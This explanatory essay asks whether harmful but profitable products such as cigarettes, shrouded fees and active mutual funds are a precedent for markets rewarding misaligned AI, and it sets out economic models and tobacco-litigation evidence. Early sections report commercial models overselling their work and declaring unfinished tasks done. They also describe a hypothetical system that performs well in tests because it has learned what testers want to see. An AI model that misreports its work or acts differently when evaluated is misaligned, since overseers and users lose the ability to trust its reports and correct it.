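# Profitable products that harmed their users, as a precedent for AI markets

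## The argument from harmful but profitable products

Some products sell well for decades while harming the people who buy them. Cigarettes are the standard example. Others include slot machines, social media feeds that hold users' attention while harming their sleep or mood, and the payment protection insurance that British banks often sold to borrowers who could never have claimed on it. Several writers on artificial intelligence treat such products as precedents. They argue that if people kept paying for things that harmed them, customers may also pay for AI systems that are misaligned, meaning systems that pursue aims neither their developer nor their user intended.

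It is not obvious why anyone would buy or sell a misaligned AI system. A company that wants its accounts done has no reason to buy a system that pursues some other goal, and a developer who sells one can expect refunds and lawsuits. Carlsmith (2021) discusses this difficulty in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long analysis for the foundation Open Philanthropy. If developers cannot give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, he expects them to have trouble selling the robots, so he does not expect robots that kill people's cats to become common. Unsafe products also cost their makers money. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft cost an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

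Carlsmith's answer rests on the third premise of a six-premise argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. The third premise is that building such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that would seek it but are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". Carlsmith grants that nobody is likely to deliberately release an obviously useless system. He worries about a system that does excellent work in every test, either because its aims and its users' aims happen to call for the same behaviour there, or because it has worked out what the testers want to see.

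Whether a developer releases that system depends on what the developer believes about it and stands to gain from it. The developer may misjudge the system, since no test covers every situation it will meet. Even a developer that correctly expects the system to misbehave later may release it for short-term profit, or in the belief that the trouble can be contained. Carlsmith illustrates the temptation with an imaginary breed of chimpanzee, cleverer than any human, that will design vaccines and win elections in return for food and entertainment but does not care about people. He thinks many would find the animals' services hard to refuse, even if they suspected the danger, and that those who refused would lose ground to rivals.

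AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) extends the point to people who know about the danger and care about it. Someone who needs a lawyer can pay $10,000 for a human or $100 for an AI system that they believe is gradually helping to disempower humanity. They choose the AI because it saves them a lot of money and one purchase adds very little to the harm. Similarly, an engineer may see a 1% chance that the model she is working on will end humanity. If she values humanity's future at less than ten times her career, the expected loss from going ahead is worth less than a tenth of her career, and calling off the project would harm her career by far more than that. If she also thinks somebody else would build the model anyway, she expects abstaining to prevent even less harm.

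Buyers of AI already seem to accept some known risk. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported in November 2025 that about 300,000 businesses used the models of Anthropic, a developer whose chief executive talks openly about the risk of losing control of them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes faults in two commercial Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which oversold their work and declared unfinished tasks finished. That account is based mostly on one researcher's use of the models on unusually hard tasks, and he does not think they were pursuing any coherent hidden goal.

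### The argument in steps

Written out, the precedent argument runs like this:

1. Markets rewarded products that harmed many of their users, and went on doing so for years.
2. They did so because sales respond to what a buyer notices at the time of purchase, while the harm came late, stayed out of sight or fell on somebody else.
3. An AI system with the wrong goals can be useful in the ways a buyer notices, and its harm can also come late, stay out of sight or fall on somebody else.
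4. Developers will find such systems easier to build than systems with the right goals, so competition will tend to bring them to market.
5. Markets may therefore reward misaligned AI.

Step 1 is a claim about history, and step 2 is an explanation of that history, which could be false even if step 1 is true. Steps 3 and 4 restate Carlsmith's premise. Step 5 is qualified with "may", so the argument is a reply to the claim that nobody would buy a misaligned system, but it does not estimate how often somebody would.

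Carlsmith's own comparison is with climate change, where emitters do not pay for most of the damage they do. Other writers make the comparison with products that hurt their own users. In a June 2025 essay, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called social media feeds "an example of misaligned AI" because they serve a user's short-term preferences by overriding the long-term ones. The commentary *Thanks For the Memos* quotes and discusses the passage. Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, reasons from the tobacco companies' deceptions to those she sees in the AI industry. *If AI is addictive, who is responsible*, an academic's commentary published by CNA, draws the parallel with gambling and social media. The parallel is inexact in places. Cigarette makers sowed doubt about the harm their products did, whereas AI companies publicise the future risks of theirs, as Kayser-Bril (2026)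 points out in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*.

Others expect markets to do better. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines them saying that "the market takes care of it", since a product has to be safe to be viable, and he disagrees. Redwood Research expects the faults that customers can easily notice and measure to improve fairly quickly, but is sceptical that commercial incentives alone will fix the rest.

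### Who bears the cost, and when

Smokers and gamblers chose to pay, so a claim that the product harmed them needs a standard other than the purchase. This section uses a user's *long-run interest*, meaning what they would choose for themselves when informed and looking back over years, rather than in the moment. A man who watches videos until two every morning, and at the end of the year wishes he had slept, was acting against his long-run interest. Platforms have usually optimised *engagement* instead, meaning measured use such as clicks, time spent and return visits. The two can differ widely. The technology newsletter jasmi.news notes that people say they want to escape their echo chambers and then balk at posts from the other side. How long the long run should be, and how far anyone should overrule a user's choice for its sake, are open questions, as *Thanks For the Memos* acknowledges.

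An *internality* is a cost that people impose on their later selves and ignore when choosing, such as the cough a smoker of twenty will have at fifty. An *externality* is a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a free-market economist, gives the example of a bakery whose noise harms nearby residents, who can bargain with the baker or move away. If the bakery pollutes a whole city's air, bargaining fails, but the city government can act. If the pollution is global, no government has authority over all of it, and politicians have little reason to hurry when the benefits come now and the damage later. The essay compares AI to this last case, with the added difficulty that people disagree about whether there is any harm at all.

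The difference affects what would fix a market. A smoker with full information and perfect self-control might quit, which would remove the internality. The client with the $100 AI lawyer is already well informed and buys anyway, because most of the harm falls on other people.

*Present bias* means giving extra weight to immediate rewards, which leads to choices one later regrets. Suppose a woman values a night's drinking at 10 and the next day's hangover at minus 12, and counts anything not immediate at 70% of its value. On Monday, thinking about Friday, she weighs a pleasure of 7 against a hangover of 8.4 and resolves to stay sober. On Friday her tastes are the same, but the pleasure is now immediate and counts in full, so she weighs 10 against 8.4 and drinks.

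Suppose a woman resolves on Monday to stay out of the bar on Friday. She is a *naive* consumer if she believes she will keep her resolution, and a *sophisticated* one if she expects to break it and books a cinema ticket for Friday to keep herself away. Economists use the same terms for hidden costs. A naive buyer takes the cheap printer, while a sophisticated buyer first asks what the ink costs. The seller may have hidden that cost, which makes it a *shrouded attribute*.

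Two further terms describe where a harm comes from. *Designed exploitation* is harm to users that follows from features the firm chose and can remove, as when a gym lets people join online in a minute but cancel only by letter. It can occur in AI products too. GOOD's *Could ChatGPT convince you to buy something?* warns that chatbots that carry advertising could steer a user's holiday plans towards whoever paid. *Goal misalignment* is an AI system pursuing aims that neither its developer nor its user intended, as when a cleaning robot, scored on how little dirt its camera sees, sweeps the dust under the rug. The two may look alike to the person harmed, but the AI forecaster Eli Lifland objected to Altman's example because of the difference between them. A social media feed does serve its company's goal, while Lifland worries most that developers will be unable to align a very capable system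 with any goal at all.

### Four tests for a precedent

A product supports step 1 only if it passes four tests. First, it must have harmed its users on balance, judged by their long-run interest. Cars kill people and antibiotics cause rashes, but both fail this test because most drivers and patients would choose them again. The test is harder to apply to a product that pleases most of its users and ruins a few. The average can mislead in that case, so the share of the seller's income that comes from those few also matters.

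The harm must have been known or knowable at the time. The CNA commentary treats makers' awareness of a product's addictive properties as a key question, and also asks whether they exploited those properties. "Knowable" covers a firm that could have discovered the harm but chose not to look. If nobody could have known that a product was harmful, we can learn little from its sales about how a market responds to evidence of harm.

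The product must have stayed profitable for years, preferably for years after the evidence of harm came out. If its sales collapsed after a season, the market worked, though slowly.

The argument also depends on cases where the harm persisted even though rivals were free to offer something better. If a monopoly or a law kept rivals out, the case is evidence about markets without competition. It is often hard to judge how free rivals were. A new social network may be free to open and still attract nobody, because everybody's friends are on another one.

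### The selection problem

People remember cigarettes because they killed so many, but few historians write about a dangerous toy that shops withdrew in its first month. Suppose 1,000 products with a hidden fault reach the market, buyers and investors drive out 950 of them within a year, and the other 50 sell for decades. The famous cases will all come from those 50. Someone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that markets always tolerate hidden faults, when in this example they do so 5% of the time.

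The published collections of cases have this problem. Guest relies on *Late lessons from early warnings*, two volumes of case studies from the European Environment Agency. The agency says the project illustrates how damaging it can be to neglect precaution, but cases that illustrate neglect cannot be used to estimate how common it is. The collections also omit harms that nobody ever traced to a product. This omission biases them in the opposite direction and is harder to correct.

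One solid case is enough to show that a market can reward a harmful product for years, but any claim about how often markets do so requires looking for counter-cases. Carlsmith himself offers one. Drug companies compete hard and gain a great deal from being first, yet he sees no race to the bottom on safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability have all raised minimum standards. Counter-cases need careful interpretation, since regulators may deserve most of the credit in the drug industry. The clearest counter-cases are those where buyers or investors left before any court or regulator made them.

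Sceptics of AI catastrophe also have to choose precedents. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that, if AI is a normal technology, its downsides, such as inequality, will probably mirror those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers all four tests.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
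|---|---|---|
| Economic models | The conditions under which competing firms go on selling a harmful product | Whether a particular market meets those conditions |
| Company documents | What a firm knew, and when | How much harm followed, and what firms knew that nobody sued |
| Regulators' records | How many customers complained and how much firms repaid | Harm that nobody reported or that broke no rule |
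| Spending data | How far a seller's income depends on its heaviest users | Whether those users regret the spending |
| Experiments | What happens to people who stop using a product, compared with similar people who carry on | Effects that take years, or that appear only when everybody stops |
| Verdicts and settlements | What a jury accepted, or what a firm would pay to end a case | The effect on users who were not in court |
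| Sales and share prices after a fault comes to light | Whether buyers and investors punished the firm | Faults that never came to light |
| Studies of regulation | Whether firms changed a product once the law obliged them to | Whether the market would have got there later by itself |

Almost all of this evidence concerns steps 1 and 2. Older products bear on steps 3 and 4 only by analogy. Direct evidence on those steps has to come from AI products, whose record is only a few years long. The relevant evidence is what happens to chatbots when developers train them on users' approval, and what developers and customers do when a system behaves in ways nobody intended.

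## Economic models of why competition leaves harmful products in place

Step 2 of the precedent argument is that buyers pay for what they can see, while the harm arrives late, out of sight or on somebody else. Where the harm falls on the buyers themselves, competition corrects it in some markets, as an economist would expect, because customers who find out leave and rivals gain by telling the rest. Economists have worked out fairly exact conditions under which competition fails to do this, which differ by the kind of harm.

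### Reputation

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked whether the threat of losing repeat business could alone keep sellers honest. In their model, no court enforces promises of quality, and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers cannot judge a product's quality before buying it, but they learn it through use and tell all other buyers at no cost. A firm that cheats one customer therefore loses all its customers by the time they next need to buy.

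Even that is not enough if competition has pushed the price of the good product down to the cost of making it. An honest firm then earns no more than it could in another trade, so it loses nothing if its customers leave. It can profit by selling a shoddy version once at the full price and then leaving the market. Buyers know that every firm has this incentive, so they refuse to pay more than the price of the shoddy version, and nobody makes the good one.

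The price must therefore be above cost to keep firms honest. A firm earns this surplus, which economists call a rent, for as long as it keeps its customers, and it stays honest if its future rents are worth more than the gain from cheating once. Klein and Leffler compare the higher price to "protection money". Rivals cannot undercut it, since buyers would take a lower price as a sign that the seller plans to cheat. Instead, firms compete by spending on things that lose their value if the firm loses its reputation, such as an elaborate shopfront or a celebrity endorsement, until entering the market is no longer profitable.

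The rent doesn't have to be large to deter cheating if the cheating is discovered quickly. When discovery takes a year and the interest rate is 5%, cheating is profitable only if it brings in more than twenty times the yearly rent.

### How long a harm has to stay hidden

Klein and Leffler let buyers discover the cheating by their next purchase, but the reasoning extends easily to harm that takes longer to come out. Suppose cheating adds *g* to a firm's yearly profit until buyers discover it after *L* years, and that from then on the firm loses a rent of *r* every year. Let *d* be the yearly discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit of money a year from now. The extra profits are worth

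g(1 + d + d^2 + … + d^(L−1)) = g(1 − d^L)/(1 − d)

and the lost rents are worth d^L·r/(1 − d). The denominators cancel, so cheating pays if

g(1 − d^L) > d^L·r.

With d = 0.9 and g = r, this requires d^L to be less than one half. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, the harm has to stay hidden for about seven years. If the rent is three times the extra profit, it has to stay hidden for a little over thirteen years. If an executive values next year's money at only 80% of this year's, perhaps because she expects to leave before the trouble starts, the required delay when g = r is just over three years.

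Reputation should therefore deter firms from selling bad hamburgers, but do little to deter them from selling a product that causes disease thirty years later. Frequent purchases help only if each one reveals something about the harm, so cigarettes are an exception to Klein and Leffler's expectation that reputation works best for goods people buy often.

The formula leaves out fines, damages and the losses that investors can impose on a company before its customers react, all of which make cheating less attractive. But it also assumes that every customer leaves once the cheating is discovered. New customers arrive who have not heard the news, and some users of a social network would rather stay than lose touch with their friends. Customers must also know which firm to blame. If they blame the whole industry, an honest firm loses its rent along with the others and has less reason to be honest.

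### Hidden prices and the curse of debiasing

Nobody is fooled in Klein and Leffler's model, because buyers who expect shoddy goods pay the price of shoddy goods. In real markets, however, some buyers do not anticipate what a product will cost them. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) asked whether competition protects these buyers when informing them costs nothing. One of their examples is the inkjet printer, whose cartridges cost ten times as much as the printer over its life. In one study they cite, only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer.

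Shrouding a price works only if some buyers are naive. If every buyer were sophisticated, those who could not find the price of printer ink would assume that it was high. Any firm with reasonable ink prices would therefore publish them, and buyers would soon recognize the firms that didn't as the worst.

Gabaix and Laibson use a hotel to illustrate what happens next. In their example, a room costs the hotel 100 to supply. Extras such as parking and telephone calls cost the hotel nothing, and a guest who has made no other arrangements pays 20 for them. A guest who plans ahead can avoid needing them by spending the equivalent of 5 in money and effort. Forty percent of guests are naive and compare hotels by the room rate alone.

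1. A hotel earns 20 on extras from 40% of its guests, which averages 8 per guest. Competing hotels give this money away in lower room rates until they only break even, so the rate falls to 92.
2. Naive guests book at 92 and end up paying 112. Sophisticated guests pay 92 and spend 5 on avoiding the extras, so their stay costs 97.
3. An honest hotel that gives the extras away has to charge 100. Naive guests see 100 against 92 and go elsewhere.
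4. The honest hotel therefore advertises, and explains to everybody what the other hotels charge for parking. A guest who understands the advertisement now compares 100 at the honest hotel with 97 at the old one. She stays where she was and takes a taxi.

In general, let α be the naive share, p̄ the most a hotel can charge for the extras, e the cost of avoiding them and c the cost of a room. Competition sets the room rate at c − αp̄. An educated guest pays that plus e at the shrouding hotel and c at the honest one, so she stays with the shrouding hotel if

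αp̄ > e,

which in the example is 8 > 5. Gabaix and Laibson write the same condition as α > e/p̄, so shrouding can last here as long as more than a quarter of guests are naive. (In their 2005 working paper α stands for the sophisticated share, and the condition reads α < 1 − e/p̄.)

If only 20% of guests were naive, the room rate would be 96 and a careful guest's stay would cost 101. A hotel offering everything for 100.50 could then attract her at a profit, and shrouding would end. A cap on charges can have the same effect. With 40% of guests naive and extras capped at 12, hotels could discount the room by only 4.80, less than the 5 it costs a careful guest to avoid the extras.

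Gabaix and Laibson call the obstacle in step 4 the "curse of debiasing". A naive guest brings the hotel a profit of 12, but costs it 8 once she is educated, so her own hotel has no reason to teach her. A rival that teaches her does not gain a customer, because an educated guest already gets a better deal at her current hotel, paid for by the naive guests. This is a counterargument to the economist Shapiro, who had argued in 1995 that competing manufacturers would inform buyers of the full cost and win them with a better overall deal.

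The hotels earn no unusual profit from this, so thin margins don't prove that an industry treats its customers well. Compared with honest pricing at 100, naive guests lose 12 each and sophisticated guests gain 3 each. Total losses exceed total gains because sophisticated guests spend 5 each to avoid something that costs nothing to provide.

A partly successful education campaign can make things worse. If it cuts the naive share from 40% to 30%, the room rate rises to 94 and the remaining naive guests pay 114. More guests also go to the trouble of avoiding the extras, which Sarver (2024) identifies as a loss in *Shrouded Attributes*, a set of lecture slides on the model. Hotels start to publish their charges only when the campaign brings the naive share below a quarter.

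Gabaix and Laibson also extend the model to repeated purchases, where naive customers pay the hidden charge a few times and then learn to avoid it. In the hotel example, if every guest faces the charge twice and naive guests learn after the first time, the naive share needed to sustain shrouding doubles to 50%, so 40% is no longer enough. They cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they hold an account. They expect any particular hidden fee to fade eventually, but new customers keep arriving, people forget, and firms invent new fees.

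### The StubHub experiment

StubHub, a ticket resale website, ran an experiment that tests the starting point of this model, whether buyers choose differently when a seller holds back part of the price. The site had been showing prices with its fees included. In 2015 it began showing some visitors, chosen at random, the full price from the start, and others a lower price, with compulsory fees of roughly 15% of the ticket price added later. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed the results in *Price Salience and Product Choice*.

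Several million StubHub users took part. Those who did not see the fees at the start spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to complete a purchase, according to the website Deceptive Patterns, which summarized the work by Blake and colleagues. They also bought better tickets. Buyers' choice of lower-quality tickets accounted for at least 28% of the revenue StubHub lost by showing fees early. StubHub's click records showed that hidden fees made prices harder to compare. Resellers also listed better seats when fees were less visible.

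The result is good evidence about a seller's incentives because it comes from real purchases and random assignment. A site that shows its full prices while its rivals do not can expect to lose substantial revenue. Blake and colleagues also found that the effect lasted beyond the first purchase and held for experienced users. This seems to conflict with the evidence that bank customers learned to avoid fees, though StubHub's fee, unlike an overdraft fee, was unavoidable for buyers.

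That difference also limits what the experiment can test. The curse of debiasing depends on educated customers avoiding the charge, and it concerns rivals trying to win those customers, whereas StubHub varied prices on a single site. Buyers also saw the total before they paid. Some may have overlooked the fee while choosing, and others may have noticed it but not wanted to start again. An extra sale does not prove regret, since the buyer may be glad of the better seat. The data came from StubHub, and Blake and colleagues disclosed that at least one of them had a potentially relevant financial relationship.

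### Products that are worse than the alternative

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, study products that informed buyers would not choose at all. They call a product socially wasteful if it costs more to supply than the extra value it gives buyers over their best alternative. In their model, buyers cannot avoid the hidden charge after buying, and the visible price cannot fall below some floor.

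A payment card with no annual fee might cost the issuer 60 a year to run and bring in 80 a year in charges that customers did not expect. Competition would lead issuers to pay people up to 20 a year to hold the card, eliminating the profit, but such payments attract many people who take the money and then use a different card. The fee therefore stops at zero, and the issuer earns 20 a year on each customer.

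An issuer could still compete by lowering the hidden charges, but it would have to tell customers about them first. Suppose informed customers value the card at 70 more than their alternative, a plain debit card. An issuer that discloses the charges can sell the card for just under 70, take the whole market and earn about 10 per customer. More competition makes this disclosure more likely. If ten equal issuers share the market and all hide the charges, each gets a tenth of the 20 earned per customer, or 2 averaged over all customers, so one of them will disclose. If there are only two, each already earns 10 on the same basis and has no reason to disclose.

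Now suppose the card is worth only 55 more than the debit card. Customers who understand the charges won't pay the 60 the card costs to run, so an issuer that reveals the charges has nothing left to sell. Customers therefore keep paying 80 for something worth 55, however many issuers compete.

Heidhues and colleagues write the general condition for a firm to keep quiet as

s(f + a − c) ≥ v − u − c,

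where s is the firm's market share, f the floor on the visible price, a the hidden charge, c the cost of supply, v the product's value to the buyer and u the value of the buyer's alternative. The left side is what the firm earns by hiding the charge, and the right side is the most it could earn by revealing it. For a wasteful product the right side is negative, so the condition holds for every firm.

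Without the price floor, a wasteful card could still survive, but competition would return the issuers' profit to customers. They would pay 60 in total and lose 5 a year, instead of the 25 they lose with the floor. The floor also gives issuers a profit on every customer they recruit, which attracts new firms and pays for advertising and sales commissions. Something similar may have happened with insurance sold alongside loans. A free app is already at a price floor of zero, although what its users unknowingly give up may be time rather than money.

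In this model, well-informed customers put pressure on sellers of a worthwhile product, but they avoid a wasteful one, so its sellers lose nothing by ignoring them. A good alternative can even help keep the bad product on the market. If a seller exposes the hidden charges, naive customers switch to the alternative, whose price competition has already driven down to cost, so the seller earns nothing by informing them.

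Heidhues and colleagues apply this to American mutual funds. Actively managed funds charge yearly fees that many investors overlook, while index funds, which follow the market, charge much less. A 1940 law effectively stops funds from paying people to join, so the joining fee can't fall below zero. The number of active funds grew from 426 in 1975, just before low-cost index funds appeared, to 7,223 in 2012. If active funds are the worse product, ordinary competition should have reduced their number.

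Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge that it is disputed whether active funds are worse. They treat the scarcity of efforts to educate investors as further evidence that active funds are inferior, since a small fund with a good product would gain by explaining its fees. That inference assumes the model is right about why firms stay silent, so it cannot also be used to test the model.

A seller will expose hidden profits if it earns more on the better product than from its share of those profits. Suppose a firm can supply a better product more cheaply than its rivals and makes $5 on each sale. It gains by exposing the hidden profits if its share of them is worth $2 per customer, but keeps quiet if that share is worth $10. Vanguard, a large seller of index funds, has tried for decades to teach investors about fees. But its margins are thin, and in 1999 it spent only $8 million on advertising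 while managing $442 billion.

### Smokers who know the risk

Customers can fail to foresee a cost even when the contract discloses it. In a more detailed model of credit cards, Heidhues and colleagues describe borrowers who plan to repay at once, put it off when the time comes and pay interest they had not expected. These borrowers may have read the whole contract, but they misjudged how they would behave. Cigarettes raise a harder question, because many smokers know that cigarettes are dangerous and keep buying them.

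Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) is the classic argument that such a smoker may be making no mistake. In their model, he takes into account that smoking today will make him want tomorrow's cigarette more and damage his later health. If he still smokes, he values the pleasure more than he minds these consequences. A testable prediction of the theory is that smokers will cut down as soon as they hear of a future price rise, because the habit has become more expensive to maintain. The theory also implies that a company could sell an addictive product for a century without creating any internality. The only grounds for intervening would then be users' ignorance or harm to other people.

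Gruber and Kőszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), accepted the prediction but not the conclusion. They found that American smokers responded to cigarette taxes that their states had passed but not yet brought into force. But people with present bias also look ahead and would respond in much the same way, so the finding is consistent with both theories. The better evidence for present bias is that smokers try to quit and fail, and that they look for ways to restrict their own future choices, which an addict in Becker and Murphy's model would have no reason to do.

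If we ignore the growth of the habit, we can give a single cigarette the same values as the night's drinking in the earlier example of present bias: a pleasure of 10 now and harm worth 12 later. A smoker without present bias turns it down, but a present-biased one smokes it because he counts the harm as only 8.4. Telling him about the harm does not help, since he already knows it is 12. A tax of 3.6, the part of the harm he ignores, would lead him to the choice he would have made in advance. In Becker and Murphy's theory, the right tax for correcting smokers' own choices is zero.

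Competition does not protect this smoker either. Suppose a rival offers him a harmless product that gives a pleasure of 1. This would serve his long-run interest better than the cigarette, which is worth 10 − 12 = −2. But at the counter he weighs the harm at only 8.4, so the cigarette seems worth 10 − 8.4 = 1.6 and he buys it. A firm could instead sell him help with quitting. He may pay for it if he is sophisticated, but if he is naive he expects to quit on his own next week.

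The two theories differ on what a purchase shows about a smoker's preferences, so researchers cannot use sales figures to determine which kind of smoker is more common. They need evidence of what smokers want when they are not about to smoke.

### Conditions for lasting harm

Public proof of harm would have a different effect in each model. In Klein and Leffler's model, every buyer hears the news and leaves, so the cheating ends. Hidden charges can survive if enough buyers miss the news, and the smoker in Gruber and Kőszegi's model keeps smoking even after hearing it. Sales in the years after the evidence came out can therefore help show which model fits a product.

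| Model | Harm to users lasts if | What would end or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Klein and Leffler, extended to slow discovery | The harm stays hidden long enough that g(1 − d^L) > d^L·r | Faster discovery, or higher rents for honest firms |
| Gabaix and Laibson | The naive share times the hidden charge exceeds the cost of avoiding it | A much smaller naive share, or a cap on the charge |
| Heidhues and colleagues | Buyers overlook the full cost of a product that is worse than its alternative; a price floor makes it profitable as well | A seller with a large margin on the better product, or a cap on the charge |
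| Becker and Murphy | Users lack information; informed users are not harmed on balance | Information |
| Gruber and Kőszegi | The pleasure now outweighs the later harm as the user discounts it, but not the harm in full | A tax equal to the ignored harm, or ways for users to bind themselves |

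## Cigarettes and the industry's own documents

Cigarettes allow an unusually close check on these models, because lawsuits forced American manufacturers to hand over their internal files. In 1999 the US government sued nine cigarette companies and two of their trade organisations, alleging that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. After a nine-month trial without a jury and with almost 14,000 exhibits, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld most of her decision in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). Kessler also ordered the companies to keep their litigation documents open to the public for 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' summary, *United States v. Philip Morris USA*.

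### What the files can prove

Company files are good evidence of what a firm knew. They can also support a finding of intent, although people seldom write down that they mean to deceive. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a court may infer that a chief executive knew smoking was addictive when he publicly denied it, if the company's researchers had repeatedly found that it was and staff had accepted the finding in internal memoranda. This inference doesn't require proof that he read any particular memorandum. Files can also show why engineers chose a certain filter or additive.

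The industry's documents cannot show how many extra cigarettes each false statement or design feature sold. To work that out, a researcher would have to know how many people would have smoked if the companies had told the truth from the start. Judge Kessler did not have to settle the question, because American fraud law requires only that a false statement concern something a reasonable buyer would consider important. Executives believed that nicotine delivery affected sales, which helps explain their choices but does not measure the effect.

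The files are also incomplete. Kessler found that the companies had destroyed documents and suppressed research. Before the trial, she fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven senior executives had broken her order to preserve evidence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. The missing papers probably make the companies seem to have known less than they did. But government lawyers picked many of the exhibits, and they had no reason to pick memoranda that showed honest doubt.

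### What the companies knew and what they said

In December 1953, after newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the presidents of five manufacturers met to plan a response. They agreed that no company would suggest its own cigarettes were less risky than others. On 4 January 1954 the industry published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. In the text reproduced by PBS, the advertisement denied that anyone had proved a link with lung cancer and promised to fund research led by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

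The companies kept calling the link between smoking and disease an open question for more than forty years. Kessler found that they had known of a scientific consensus on lung cancer by January 1964 at the latest, according to a later opinion in the case, *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia). The evidence that the companies lied is therefore stronger for the years after 1964 than for the Frank Statement, which appeared while the science was still developing.

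The D.C. Circuit reviewed many cases in which the tobacco industry's public statements differed from what it knew privately. The Tobacco Institute, mentioned below, was one of the industry's trade organisations.

| Years | Inside the companies | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that the company sold nicotine, "an addictive drug" | The industry called the link with cancer an open question |
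| 1969–71 | Philip Morris's head of research gave its president information about smoking in pregnancy | The president denied on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies |
| 1978 | A British American Tobacco memorandum reported that most habitual smokers who switch to a weaker brand take in more tar to get their usual nicotine | Companies promoted low-tar brands as less harmful |
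| 1981 | Industry consultants reported that the Tobacco Institute knew a study linking secondhand smoke to lung cancer was correct | The Institute's advertisements claimed that the study contained a statistical error |
| 1985–88 | Philip Morris's top managers learned that most smokers wished they did not smoke | The Institute likened giving up smoking to giving up any other habit |
| 1991–97 | A Reynolds research report acknowledged that the company was basically in the nicotine business | Philip Morris's chief executive compared cigarettes to Gummi Bears |

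The 1985 finding is the most relevant to whether cigarettes served their users' long-run interest. Philip Morris had research showing that most of its customers would rather not have been smokers, and it kept selling cigarettes to them.

### Nicotine, smoke chemistry and filters

Kessler found that the companies designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction. They could adjust the dose through the blend of leaves, the paper, the filter and the use of reconstituted tobacco, a sheet made from processed tobacco. They also used additives such as ammonia to control the acidity of the smoke.

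Acidity matters because nicotine takes two forms. In acidic smoke most of it is bound in salts. In less acidic smoke more of it is "free", and free nicotine evaporates and crosses the body's membranes more easily. In water, the free share is roughly

1/(1 + 10^(8 − pH)),

so raising the pH from 6 to 7 raises the free share from about 1% to about 9%. Smoke is more complicated than water, and researchers disagree about how much ammonia changes the nicotine a smoker absorbs. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Designed for Addiction* (2014) describes ammonia as a way of speeding nicotine to the brain. The statement that Kessler later drafted for the companies to publish was more cautious and mentioned only that ammonia makes a cigarette taste less harsh. The companies' own published work on additives does not settle the matter. Wertz, Kyriss and colleagues (2011), in *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette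 Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered*, compared Philip Morris's papers on the subject with its internal documents and concluded that readers could not take the papers at face value.

Filter ventilation is the clearest example of a design that changed the measured tar more than the harm. Tiny holes in the paper around the filter let in air, which dilutes the smoke. In the standard American test, a machine took one 35-millilitre puff a minute. If the holes supplied half of each puff, the machine drew only 17.5 millilitres of smoke, and the measured tar fell by about half.

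A smoker who wants the usual amount of nicotine can take a 70-millilitre puff instead, which contains 35 millilitres of smoke, as much as the machine would have drawn from a cigarette without holes. The smoker can also cover the holes with fingers or lips, inhale more deeply or smoke more cigarettes. Researchers call this *compensation*, and smokers often do it without noticing. *Approaches for the design of reduced toxicant emission cigarettes* explains that the share of air entering through the holes typically falls as the flow rises, so drawing harder also weakens their effect.

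The companies understood compensation earlier than public health officials did. *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy* recounts that in 1966 the US Public Health Service concluded that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine were probably less harmful. By the late 1960s and early 1970s the companies knew that low-tar brands were unlikely to help, but sold them anyway as "health reassurance" to smokers who might otherwise have quit.

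R.J. Reynolds (2010) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that words such as "light" accurately summarised the machine's readings. The appeals court had already rejected this argument because some "light" cigarettes had higher readings than regular cigarettes from the same company. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

How fully smokers compensate is disputed. Reason's *More Co-Conspirators in the Light Cigarette 'Fraud'* argues that studies generally find only partial compensation, so some smokers of light cigarettes may have taken in less tar. It also blames the federal government and anti-smoking activists for encouraging the belief that low tar meant low risk. Kessler found that low-tar smokers inhale essentially as much as other smokers. Even if they inhaled somewhat less, the machine readings greatly overstated the difference.

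### Sales after the evidence came out

American cigarette sales grew in the decades after the danger became public, but they should have collapsed if all informed customers left, as in Klein and Leffler's model. Sales dipped during the cancer scare of 1953 and 1954 but soon recovered as smokers moved to filters. Filter cigarettes grew from 1.4% of the market in 1952 to more than 40% by the end of the decade, according to *Illusion of filtration*. In 1964 the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Americans smoked about 511 billion cigarettes that year and about 640 billion in 1981, when consumption peaked.

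Much of that rise came from population growth, since the number of cigarettes per adult had already peaked in 1963. News of the danger did reduce smoking, but slowly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counted 173.5 billion cigarettes sold in 2022, a little over a quarter of peak annual sales. Taxes, smoking bans and advertising limits also contributed to the decline.

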